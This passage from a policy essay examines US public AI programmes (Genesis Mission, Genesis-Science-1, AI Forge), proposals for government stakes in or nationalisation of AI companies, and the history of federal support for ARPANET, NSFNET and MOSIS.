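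Little of this seems to be cash. The October pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits. The July pledges included some direct funding, along with cloud services, access to models, scientific expertise and research partnerships. A credit lets a laboratory use a certain amount of a company's service without paying, and the laboratory can spend it only with that company. If the company values the credit at its normal selling price, providing it costs the company less than the stated value.

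The pledges are still useful, because a scientist with free access to a leading model can immediately do things that no public model currently allows. But the companies also stand to gain, since researchers who build their software around one firm's tools may well keep paying for them when the credits run out. The two largest donors are also suppliers. The Department of Energy is installing a machine called Lux in partnership with AMD, and two others, Equinox and Solstice, with Nvidia and Oracle, according to its *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026). A department that relies on a few firms for its chips, models and donations is not in a strong position to bargain with them. Sitaraman and Pascal raised this concern about federal AI programmes before Genesis existed.

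### Genesis-Science-1

The Genesis project that comes closest to a public model is Genesis-Science-1, which the department and Arcee AI, an American company that trains open-weight models, announced in July 2026. They plan a language model with about a trillion weights, compared with 400 billion in Arcee's earlier Trinity Large. Software around the model will let it carry out long scientific tasks, such as repairing old code or restarting a simulation that failed halfway. Humans will stay in charge of anything that affects safety, security, publication or the amount of computing used.

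Arcee AI is doing most of the work of building the model. In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), it writes that it has secured the computing and will handle training, post-training and preparing the release. It is basing the model on the next generation of its own Trinity family. One might have expected the department to supply the computing, since it owns some of the world's largest supercomputers. The department has also invited other infrastructure providers to offer capacity for training or evaluation.

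The department's main contribution is scientific. Its researchers will help choose the problems and provide data and "environments", which are simulated workplaces where the model practises a task and receives a score. The department has also opened a website, hosted by Argonne National Laboratory, where universities, companies and others can offer material. It wants scientific text, code and documentation for pretraining. For post-training, it wants worked examples by experts, complete research workflows, and tests the model has not seen. Arcee particularly welcomes research material that published papers leave out, such as partial runs and error messages.

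Each offer passes through five stages of review. Reviewers consider whether the material suits the science, who holds the rights to it, whether experts are available to support and evaluate it, and whether it will work technically, then make a final selection. The Department of Energy governs the process, with advice from academic, laboratory and industry partners. The first applicants to offer pretraining data had a tight timetable, with applications due by August 14 and data from those selected due by August 28. Further rounds should follow about every three months.

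Contributors keep ownership of their material and set the terms for its use. This should encourage laboratories and companies to share data they would otherwise keep private, but it may also prevent the partners from publishing all of the training data. The partners have promised the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations. Releasing the weights would make Genesis-Science-1 an open-weight model, but it would be fully open only if they also published its training data and code.

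Arcee calls the department's scientists the true test of whether the model's work holds up. Contributors will supply some of the tests, and selected contributors will get early access to evaluate the system. They know the science well, which is an advantage over generic benchmarks, but they are also participants in the project, so outsiders would want an independent evaluation too. In their July and August announcements, the partners promised open weights without specifying a licence, who will own the weights, or who will have the final say over how the model behaves. These are important gaps in a project that the Department of Energy (2026) calls "a shared public asset".

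Arcee promised a release "later this year", but there was no sign of one by early December 2026, so the partnership can't yet be judged by its results. If the model comes out as planned, it will, unlike cloud credits, let a laboratory store its own copy, keep the same version for years, retrain it on sensitive data without sending that data to anyone, and carry on if Arcee changes its plans or fails. The laboratory would still need Arcee, or somebody else, for the next generation.

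The department has made a different arrangement with Reflection AI, another American open-model company. Reflection will supply models that the national laboratories can customise, and will use the department's computing to deploy them in research projects, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, argues that scientists need full access to a model to understand and adapt it. Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when it made the deal. In both cases the government has chosen to support a private open-model company rather than assemble its own training team, even though its laboratories employ many of the scientists who will help shape the models.

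### AI Forge

AI Forge fits the argument about neglected research more closely than the other two programmes. DARPA and NSF designed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI systems and sets standards for them. The programme began with three subjects: interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does; AI control, the study of how to keep a model within set limits and verify that it stays there; and adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly when somebody is trying to trick or sabotage it.

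Companies do some of this work themselves because they also need reliable products. But a military commander who relies on a model under attack needs stronger guarantees than most customers will pay for. To choose the problems, DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They settled on 15 research challenges, which the programme plans to revisit every six months. The agenda for the second cycle adds a fourth subject, assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. It includes the problem of checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts.

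Universities compete for the money in a process much like DARPA's usual one, but faster. Each may submit one proposal per cycle. A governing council picks some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to produce and demonstrate results. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the applications and contracts. The first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Marge (2026), in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, had earlier suggested a range from $750,000 to $3 million or more.

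Those sums cover salaries, tuition, travel and overheads. Computing is separate, and teams estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need. With $1.5 million, a team can hire several researchers for a year to study a frontier model that somebody else trained, but that is far too little to train one. The partnership with companies makes most sense here, because research on controlling the most capable models is of limited use if the researchers can only experiment on weak ones.

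Nearly 130 universities and other institutions responded to the first call from DARPA's AI Forge programme. In August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so AI Forge had not yet produced research results. Winning teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone reuse it, including a regulator or a future public laboratory.

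There is reason for some caution about letting companies help set the agenda. DARPA's *AI Forge* page says that companies that take part can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Companies know a lot about how their models fail, and an agenda written without them might miss the most important problems. However, they also have an interest in which tests become standard, because government purchases of their products may one day depend on those tests. Sponsorship by military and intelligence agencies offers some protection, since these agencies are also customers and will suffer if the tests are too easy.

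### How public each programme is

The four meanings of "public" set out at the start, which concern who pays, owns, governs and uses, separate these programmes quite clearly.

| Programme | Who pays | Who owns the main assets | Who decides | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | NSF, other agencies and private donors | Universities, agencies and companies keep their own machines and models | NSF, with the operations centre | US researchers, educators and students |
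| Genesis Mission | Mostly the Energy Department's science budget, plus pledges from partners | The government owns the laboratories; companies keep the models and services they lend | The White House and the Energy Department | Mainly the laboratories and funded teams |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Arcee secures the computing; the partners have not announced how they split the cost | Not announced | The department selects contributions; Arcee trains the model | Anyone able to run it, once Arcee releases the weights |
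| AI Forge | DARPA, NSF and other government sponsors | Teams release their results under open-source licences | A governing council selects the projects | Anyone can reuse the published results |

The government has the most control over which research it supports and the least over the general-purpose models researchers use. An Energy Department official can prioritize fusion over astronomy, but can't decide what data OpenAI trains on, how its model responds to a dangerous request, or when the company retires a version that a laboratory's software depends on. A large contract could give the government some influence over these decisions, but credits donated by the company give it very little.

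Access is also narrow, except where a programme publishes its results or weights. A veteran cannot get help with a benefits claim from NAIRR or a fusion model, and most people will gain indirectly, through better medicines, materials or safety methods. Supporters of current policy can reasonably reply that these gains may be worth more than another chatbot.

The government could still build a public model later, using the data sets, tests and safety methods from these programmes, and perhaps some of the machines. In the meantime, Genesis-Science-1 is the obvious place to seek more public control, because the department is supplying scientific data and expertise that Arcee cannot easily get elsewhere. In return, the department could ask for ownership of the weights, full access for outside auditors, or a vote on how the next version behaves.

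## Two alternatives to a new public lab: private development, and public ownership of existing labs

Two groups of critics see no need for a new public laboratory. One would keep the government out of building AI models altogether, and the other wants the public to own existing laboratories.

### The case for leaving models to companies

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, answered Klein's call for a public model in the Washington Examiner in June 2026. It grants that government is good at running programmes with clear rules, such as Social Security payments, but argues that government is too slow at building commercial services, so a public model would be obsolete before it was finished. It cites the federal tax agency, which recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems and move off a programming language that private businesses have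 almost stopped using. It also cites Healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website, which failed at launch after years of preparation.

Sitaraman and Pascal cite the same failure as a reason for the government to hire its own engineers. One botched website can't settle the matter, because private contractors built it and public officials managed them.

The institute also expects politics to make a public model more expensive. Members of Congress would fight to get the data centre into their district or to keep it out, and a later administration might insist on union labour or American-made equipment. It says this happened with the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Schneier and Sanders avoid much of this problem by keeping data centres privately owned, but Sitaraman and Pascal don't, because they want the government to own them.

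#### Lockwood's critique

Glenn Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* is the most detailed reply to advocates of public AI. It responds to Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost claim by claim. Lockwood is an engineer who worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before moving to the AI infrastructure business, so he now earns his living in the industry he defends. He says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy.

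Sitaraman and Pascal hope that a "more affordable mission-driven staff" would build public systems and evaluate what companies offer to sell. Lockwood's main objection is that no such staff exists in AI. He argues that the government would have to pay leading engineers more than it pays the president, and he doubts that even this would be enough. He adds that ambitious people dislike slow decisions and colleagues who can't be fired. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that having to change how government hires is "a feature, not a bug" of their plan. That may be a good reason to attempt the reform, but it doesn't make the reform easier.

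Lockwood also accuses them of ignoring partnerships that work. Contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, have bought supercomputers from technology companies for decades without the government having to make its own chips. Much AI software is also open to everyone. Developers use PyTorch, a free toolkit that a neutral foundation oversees, for a great deal of large-scale training, and government engineers could start contributing to it now.

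These are fair points against a government that insists on owning every layer of the technology, but they are weaker against a public laboratory as such, because Oak Ridge is one. The government owns it and sets its mission, while a contractor employs the staff. A public AI laboratory could use the same arrangement, which would also ease Lockwood's worry about what would happen to a public data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget. During one such failure, his employer kept paying him because it was a contractor. Idle chips would still waste a lot of money, but a laboratory that charged its users, like the utilities proposed in *Airbus for AI*, would be less exposed to budget failures.

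Lockwood is also sceptical about the government's supercomputers. He would like to see a leading one train a model with a trillion weights to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper about it. Genesis-Science-1 should be about that size, but it does little to address his doubts because Arcee is securing the computing power.

Sitaraman and Pascal complain that companies neglect things like veterans' benefits. Lockwood's best argument is that a tool for veterans is an application, which runs on a model and costs far less than the model and its data centres, so the government could pay for the tool and rent the model. This seems right for a benefits adviser, and it would probably help veterans sooner. The argument works less well for people like Schneier and Sanders, who object to the model itself, because a customer who rents a finished model has no say in how its owner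 trained it.

The two sides disagree in a similar way about safety research. Sitaraman and Pascal want government researchers to build frontier models so that they can inspect them fully. Lockwood calls this "not tractable, full stop", because it would mean competing directly with the largest AI companies. He recommends building trust with the companies and studying their models, which is roughly what AI Forge now does. This approach is much cheaper, but researchers see only what each company agrees to show them.

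#### Competition and free models

Sitaraman and Pascal warn that firms with little competition abuse their power and stop innovating. Lockwood finds this baffling in an industry where people work more than 60 hours a week to stay ahead of their rivals. He asks which layer of the industry they mean. The answer matters because laboratories compete fiercely to sell models, while a few firms dominate chips and cloud computing. Lockwood disputes even that dominance, noting that both Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips. He adds that both companies depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, a dependence that a new American public laboratory would not change.

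Competition also leads some companies to give their models away. Schneier argues in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* that small businesses, nonprofits and entrepreneurs could build on a publicly funded model, but they can already build on open-weight ones. Schneier and Nathan Sanders concede in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that open-source and Chinese developers are only a few months behind the leaders and give away models like those the leaders sell. The case for relying on the market is strong for an entrepreneur who wants a cheap, capable model today. Advocates of public AI reply that companies can stop releasing models, and that the public has no vote on how the next one behaves.

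Some supporters of private development would still tax and regulate companies. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. He objects to government ownership of any kind, including small shareholdings, because he thinks it would lead officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* predicts that investors would start looking for firms favored by the federal government, and that start-ups would have to hire lobbyists. It also warns that a government shareholder could influence what a model tells its users. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) calls the entanglement of government and industry the most imminent source of risk in AI.

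### What 5% of OpenAI would bring

That entanglement may happen anyway, partly at the companies' request. Altman had been discussing a government stake with White House officials for more than a year when the talks became public in June 2026, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). President Trump confirmed his interest and said the public would become "a partner with the companies". In July the *Financial Times* reported a more specific idea, under which OpenAI and other leading American AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to a government fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. This would probably need an act of Congress, according to *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026).

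Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that would be a single payment of roughly $125 each. A permanent fund would keep most of its shares and might pay out 5% a year, which is $2.13 billion, or about $6 a person. If the government spent that $2.13 billion on a public model instead, the budget would equal about three weeks of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure.

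The fund would need cash to pay out even $6 a person. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, and without dividends the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in OpenAI would shrink from 5% to about 3% in a decade, and it would lose any votes attached to the shares it sold.

The government's number of votes would depend on the kind of share it received, and the talks have produced no published terms. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 shares with one vote each, the government held five, and a motion needed more than 50 votes to pass. The government's votes would change the result only if the other shareholders were almost evenly divided, with between 46 and 50 of their 95 votes in favour. Many technology companies also give founders and other insiders shares with extra votes. If insiders held 20 of the 100 shares, with ten votes per share, the government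 would have five of 280 votes, or less than 2%.

| Government's holding | Value, with OpenAI worth $852 billion | Share of votes | What it could do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, one vote per share | $42.6 billion | 5% | Decide a very close vote |
| 5%, with insiders holding 20% in ten-vote shares | $42.6 billion | 1.8% | Almost nothing |
| 5%, non-voting | $42.6 billion | None | Nothing |
| 50% of every class of share | $426 billion | 50% | Block any motion, and pass one with a single extra vote |
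| One "golden share" | Close to nothing | A veto on listed matters | Stop the decisions named in its terms |

The last row is included because a financial stake and control can be separated. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel, and has since taken shareholdings in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*. A golden share in OpenAI could in principle include a veto over the release of dangerous models. The reported offer is only a financial stake. Shareholders mostly vote on directors and mergers, so 5% of the votes would not let the public decide what a model refuses to do or what data it learns from.

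The government already has more say than that without owning a stake. NBC Palm Springs reports that, around the time of the talks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and export controls delayed Anthropic's most advanced models until officials lifted them. A stake could make the government less willing to use this power. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would gain a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to restrict an OpenAI model. If a restriction cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a fund that owned 5% of the company would lose about $4.3 billion.

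This is also the main objection from supporters of public AI, who argue much as the free-market think tanks do. Sanders and Schneier expect a government that owns shares to weaken regulation, discourage competition and promote AI whether or not it is being used responsibly. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies. In their view, the stakes have not made the companies greener, and the government's dependence on oil companies has held back its own climate policy. They argue that AI billionaires would give up shares willingly because they expect to get more back in favourable policy. They would rather tax AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and shape the technology separately through a public model.

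Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, tries to make public ownership workable by deliberately giving up control. He would put the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and cap or suspend its votes. The companies would remain subject to competition law, liability and safety rules. In return for public help such as computing or energy, he would also ask them for cheap computing for universities, access for researchers and safety testing. This is probably the safest way to hold a small stake. The public would get a share of the returns and some useful services, and the law would govern how models behave.

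No company had announced such a deal by early December. Reports in June disagreed on whether Anthropic was involved in the talks. Its involvement matters because a fund that held only OpenAI would profit when OpenAI took customers from its rivals. Meanwhile, some Americans are about to get a stake through public pension funds. Hornstein reported in late October, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, that some of the largest plans stood to gain from AI companies long before any national fund existed.

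### Senator Sanders's fund

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont (not Nathan Sanders, Schneier's co-author) wants the public to have both the money and the control. His bill, introduced on June 18, would take half of every AI company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. It covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. Companies that also do other business would have to separate it from their AI business, so that the public owned half of the AI business only.

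The companies would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the government, which would halve every existing owner's stake. The same would apply to each class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. If a company issued more shares later, it would owe the government an equal number.

The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. The fund would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 per American if all of it went to direct payments. These yearly payments would shrink if the companies' value fell. The summary says the companies would bear such losses, which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

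A commission of seven would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Separate seats would go to people representing labour, privacy and public safety, and to experts in AI safety and in managing large funds. The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company. Sanders says in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have as many board members as the other owners. According to the American Action Forum, the commission's directors would have to pursue its goals, including worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, even when this hurt the company's finances. Other shareholders could not sue them for it, or sue private directors who voted with them.

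Of the shareholding schemes, this one gives the public the most say in how models behave. Half the votes are enough to stop a release or remove a chief executive's plans from the agenda, and the legal protection would make it easier to win the one extra vote needed to order something new, such as a safety test or a ban on selling users' conversations. The control would still be indirect, because voters elect a president and senators, who choose commissioners, who choose directors, who instruct managers. It would also conflict with the payments, because holding back a profitable but dangerous model would reduce the value of a fund that households had come to rely on, and the commission has to protect "financial solvency" as well as safety.

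The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that the same commission would place directors with the same goals in companies that are supposed to compete. American law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two rivals, because that makes collusion easier. The bill bars the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but that rule would be hard to enforce on directors who all answer to one body. The rule might also get in the way of safety. If commissioners wanted every laboratory to delay the same dangerous kind of model, a court might have to decide whether that counted as prohibited coordination.

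David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). When Sanders published the text, Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill, which lapses when the current session ends in early January. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

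### Turning the companies into public agencies

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would go further than the senator, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic failed. They think failure is quite possible, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and perform much like their rivals. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they propose that if investors give up on the companies, the government should take them over and divide each in two. The teams that design models would become something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become public utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they could charge.

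Full public ownership of an existing lab would give the public a direct say in how its models behave, which a shareholding does not. A public agency could train only on licensed data, refuse money from advertisers and decide how much computing power to devote to a new model. The agency would also start with working models and experienced teams, which is the main advantage over building a lab from nothing.

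The government might not keep the companies' scientists and engineers for long, though Schneier and Sanders say they are a large part of what makes the companies valuable. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service, and they accept that unhappy employees could leave if any private laboratory still paid more. Google would very likely still be hiring. If the employees left, the government would own model weights that would soon be out of date and data centres that had been losing money. It could have downloaded models nearly as good for free if open-weight models are only a few months behind, as Schneier and Sanders say.

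A rescue could also become a bailout. Schneier and Sanders rule out generous payments to executives and investors, and Kalash would forbid automatic rescues, but a government would be under pressure to pay if it suddenly faced losing a service used by millions of people and many of its own offices. It would do better to settle the terms beforehand. Kalash suggests requiring companies that receive public support to guarantee continued service to public agencies and to deposit their safety documents and essential parts of their systems with a third party.

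Neither company had failed by early December 2026, so this remains a plan for an emergency. The journalist Spencer Ackerman doesn't want to wait for an emergency. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he argued at the end of October that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Taking over a healthy company would cost far more than taking over a bankrupt one. Paying OpenAI's owners in full at its March valuation would cost $852 billion, nearly a hundred times NSF's 2026 budget.

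## What DARPA and NSF did for computing and the internet

Advocates of public AI often note that the government built the internet, and their critics can rightly answer that companies run it now. How useful the example is depends on who paid at each stage, who did the work, and why the government gave up a network that was working well.

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the standard history of federal support for computing, reports that the government financed most of the country's early digital computers and has provided the vast majority of money for university research in the field. Many of its case studies cover technologies that succeeded, such as relational databases and the internet, so the book is better evidence of how public money can produce a useful technology than of how often it does.

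### ARPANET

In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), as DARPA was then called, hired the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider to run its computing office. Licklider had argued two years earlier that computers would soon be powerful enough to work with people on scientific problems. He left in 1964, but he convinced his successors to keep funding difficult, long-term research. The office's program managers were typically academics on two-year terms, and they already had much of the freedom that DARPA program managers have today.

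Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, worried that ARPA was paying for similar expensive computers at each of its contractors' sites. He proposed an experiment in which researchers at one site would use the machines at another, and recruited Larry Roberts from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to oversee it. The National Research Council calls the popular story that ARPA built the network to survive a nuclear war a myth, and traces it to separate work on that problem by Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation.

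Baran was one of the inventors of packet switching, the method the new network used. A telephone call held a line open from start to finish, and holding a line open this way wastes capacity when computers exchange data in short bursts. In packet switching, the sending computer cuts a message into small units, each labelled with its destination, and the network forwards each unit independently. Researchers at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a public body, had developed the same idea. Telephone engineers were sceptical, and Taylor recalled that some at Bell Labs told him flatly in 1967 that packet switching wouldn't work.

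When Roberts invited bids to build a four-site network, more than 100 organisations responded, but IBM and Control Data, two leading computer makers, chose not to bid. In December 1968 ARPA gave the contract to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. BBN adapted a Honeywell minicomputer into a switch the size of a large refrigerator, which connected the computers at each site to leased telephone lines. Engineers installed the first switch at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969 and the second at the Stanford Research Institute a month later. The University of California at Santa Barbara and the University of Utah soon joined.

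ARPA wanted its researchers to share computers over its network, ARPANET, but they were much keener on electronic mail, which BBN's Ray Tomlinson introduced in 1972. By 1975 ARPANET had nearly 100 nodes, and the Defense Communications Agency took over its operation. ARPA was a research agency and, in the National Research Council's words, "was not prepared to support an operational network".

Most academics could not use ARPANET. In 1979 the United States had 120 university computer science departments, but only 15 of the network's 61 sites were at those universities, according to Kesan and Shah's *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001). The network was also expensive, with switching equipment costing $100,000 to $200,000 a site in 1982, according to testimony to Congress collected in Habermann, Hood and colleagues' *Management of NSF Network* (1992). Official rules limited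 ARPANET to government business, so a commercial network, Telenet, started in 1975 to serve other customers.

### TCP/IP

ARPA was also paying for experimental radio and satellite networks, which handled delays and errors differently from telephone lines. In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf began designing common rules for connecting such networks. The result, TCP/IP, gives every computer an address, sets a standard format for packets, and lets the computers at each end control the flow of data and recover from errors. Teams at Stanford, BBN and University College London turned the design into working software under ARPA contracts. ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983.

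ARPA also paid the University of California at Berkeley to build networking into its version of Unix, an operating system. Researchers adopted it quickly because they could read and change the source code. Companies made important contributions too. Bell Labs had written the original Unix, and Xerox, without direct government funding, developed Ethernet, which links computers within a building. But the big computer companies mostly sold proprietary networks that competed with ARPA's technology. Nobody owned TCP/IP, so any manufacturer could build equipment that used it.

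### NSFNET

NSF entered networking to serve researchers who lacked access to ARPANET. In 1980 it awarded a grant to plan CSNET, a network open to all computer scientists. NSF required CSNET to become self-supporting, and CSNET did so by charging companies up to $30,000 a year and universities $5,000 or less.

NSF's decision to fund supercomputer centres led to a bigger project, because researchers across the country needed a way to reach the centres. In 1985 NSF hired Dennis Jennings, who had run a university network in Ireland, to lead the project. He decided that the new network, NSFNET, would be for general use rather than only for supercomputing. A national backbone would connect regional networks, which would connect campuses, and all of them would use TCP/IP.

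NSF paid for the first NSFNET backbone, which began operating in 1986. It joined five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research centre at 56,000 bits a second and was overloaded within a year. In 1985 NSF had also given DARPA $4 million to connect 40 more colleges to ARPANET. The Defense Communications Agency, which by then ran ARPANET, did not finish until 1990, when the faster NSFNET had already made the connections redundant. Engineers installed and removed some of the equipment in the same week. This account comes from Frazer's *NSFNET*, the final report of Merit, which ran the backbone that replaced the first one.

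#### The agreement with Merit, IBM and MCI

In June 1987 NSF invited bids to build and run a faster backbone. It received six and judged three technically adequate, priced at $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. NSF chose the cheapest bid, although that bid did not have the highest technical rating. It came from Merit, a nonprofit consortium of Michigan universities, with IBM and the telephone company MCI as partners. IBM promised $10 million in equipment and services, MCI offered a $5 million discount on its lines, and the state of Michigan promised another $5 million. These pledges totaled $20 million, more than the $14 million NSF was due to pay.

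IBM supplied the switches and software, MCI supplied the lines, and Merit managed the project and staffed an operations centre day and night. IBM wanted experience with TCP/IP, which most campuses used but IBM's large computers handled badly. MCI wanted to learn about carrying data. NSF used a cooperative agreement because an ordinary grant would have given it too little influence over the work. NSF officials joined fortnightly calls and quarterly meetings with the partners, and brought in outside experts for a two-day review after 18 months.

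The new backbone opened on schedule in July 1988, with 13 sites and lines that carried 1.5 million bits a second. By late 1991 the partners had raised the speed to 45 million, about 800 times that of the 1986 network. This second upgrade took twice as long as the first because nobody sold suitable switches and telephone companies had little experience of sending data at that speed. Traffic rose from 200 million packets a month in August 1988 to 11 billion in early 1992, while the five-year cost to NSF doubled from $14 million to $28 million, according to *Testimony of Dr. Stephen S. Wolff* (Wolff, 1992). Wolff, who directed NSF's networking division, also reported that a switch for the 1.5-million-bit lines by then cost well under $10,000, whereas a much slower one had cost $120,000 before NSFNET.

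By the time the backbone closed in 1995, it linked more than 50,000 networks in 93 countries. NSF had spent $57.9 million on it over seven and a half years. That figure leaves out most of the public cost. NSF spent more than $200 million on the whole NSFNET programme, including grants to regional networks and campuses, and other public bodies probably spent over $2 billion on related networking, by the estimates Kesan and Shah cite. One regional network, Westnet, estimated that each federal dollar brought in $31 from state and local sources.

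The companies' contribution is harder to determine. Advanced Network & Services (ANS), a nonprofit that the partners created in 1990 to run the backbone, often said it contributed twice as much as NSF. The journalist Gordon Cook examined its tax documents and found that it had put in 4% more than the government on the most generous reading, and had made a profit on a stricter one.

#### Who could use it, and who could sell it

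NSF's acceptable-use policy limited the backbone to research and education. For example, the legal database Lexis could serve law students over it but not Apple's legal department. NSF enforced the policy by an honour system, and witnesses told Congress that violations, such as personal email, were common. NSF's lawyers thought the policy was as liberal as the agency's founding law allowed.

The policy encouraged a private industry to form, because companies that wanted to send ordinary business traffic needed a network without NSF's restrictions, and several new firms offered one. Virtually all the later commercial backbone companies grew out of the nonprofit regional networks that NSF had helped start. For example, two founders of New York's regional network set up Performance Systems International (PSI) in 1989. Some of these companies linked their networks in 1991 through the Commercial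 Internet Exchange.

They soon had to compete with NSF's own contractor. In September 1990 Wolff agreed that ANS could sell commercial access to the facilities that carried NSFNET. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the government would share the cost of an expensive network with business users, and ANS argued that its commercial fees would subsidise researchers and teachers. But NSF did not announce the decision for about a year, and gave no other company the same right. In 1992 PSI's chief executive told Congress that the deal was like "giving a federal park to K-mart". ANS also refused the exchange's standard terms for connecting to its rivals until the summer of 1992, when it accepted a provisional arrangement.

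Congress asked NSF's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general found almost no record of why NSF had made the decision, and no sign that anyone inside or outside the agency had reviewed it, but concluded that opening the network to commerce was consistent with NSF's mission. In 1992, Congress changed the law to allow wider commercial use if it made the network more valuable for research and education.

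Kesan and Shah blame much of the trouble on the original agreement, which had no terms on commercial use because nobody had planned for it in 1987. They are the harshest critics of the episode, while Frazer, who wrote for the organisation that held the contract, calls the episode a triumph. Their accounts agree on the main facts. A public agency built an excellent network and then made one of the most important decisions about it in private.

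### The handover

NSF had always expected companies to take over. Wolff thought NSF's job was to create the first demand and that a government agency shouldn't compete with viable businesses, according to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), a history of the network. He also told Frazer that NSF had only so much money and that "if you don't stop doing old things, then you can't start any new things". Senator Al Gore, the Bush administration and the telephone companies disagreed about who should pay for the early years of a national network, but nobody with much influence wanted the government to own it permanently.

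Handing the existing backbone to companies would have created a private monopoly, so NSF redesigned the system. After receiving 240 pages of public comments on a draft, it published a final plan in May 1993. Regional networks would buy service from competing commercial backbones, which would exchange traffic at access points run by telephone companies. To help the regional networks pay for this service, NSF gave them subsidies that declined over four years. It also paid MCI to run a smaller, faster network for researchers. NSF shut down the NSFNET backbone on April 30, 1995 and announced the following year that it would stop sponsoring the access points.

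A review in Reason, a libertarian magazine, notes that the handover replaced a single government contractor with several competing companies. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* says there is little doubt that the way NSF did this contributed greatly to the internet's growth. Netscape's first web browser, released shortly before, also contributed. The web itself came from publicly funded laboratories. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau created it at CERN, and Marc Andreessen wrote Mosaic, the browser that made it popular, at one of NSF's supercomputer centres.

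Kesan and Shah accept that privatisation was right but think NSF did it badly. NSF did not require backbone companies to connect with their competitors on fair terms. When a large network refuses to connect with a small one, the large network has less to lose, because customers most want to reach the network most other people use. They write that by 2001 a handful of companies dominated the industry and could charge more than smaller rivals. Economies of scale might have produced some of this concentration under any rules, but a duty to connect would have been much easier to impose in 1993, when NSF was still paying for the network.

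The government also gave up a chance to reserve part of the new system for the public. Senator Daniel Inouye proposed setting aside about a fifth of the nation's network capacity for noncommercial use. Opponents attacked the proposal on technical grounds and as a giveaway, and it failed.

### MOSIS and the design of chips

DARPA's programme in very large-scale integration (VLSI), the design of chips with many thousands of transistors, began in the late 1970s. At that time, university researchers could design a chip on paper but rarely afford to have one made. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox had simplified the rules of chip design so that students could learn them in a single course. They and their colleagues also showed that many universities could split the cost of making chips by putting their designs on one wafer, the disc of silicon from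 which manufacturers cut chips.

DARPA made this a regular service in 1981. The Metal Oxide Semiconductor Implementation Service (MOSIS), at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, collected designs over the network, combined them and sent them to commercial factories. Researchers got finished chips within weeks or months. NSF helped pay for university classes and research groups to use it.

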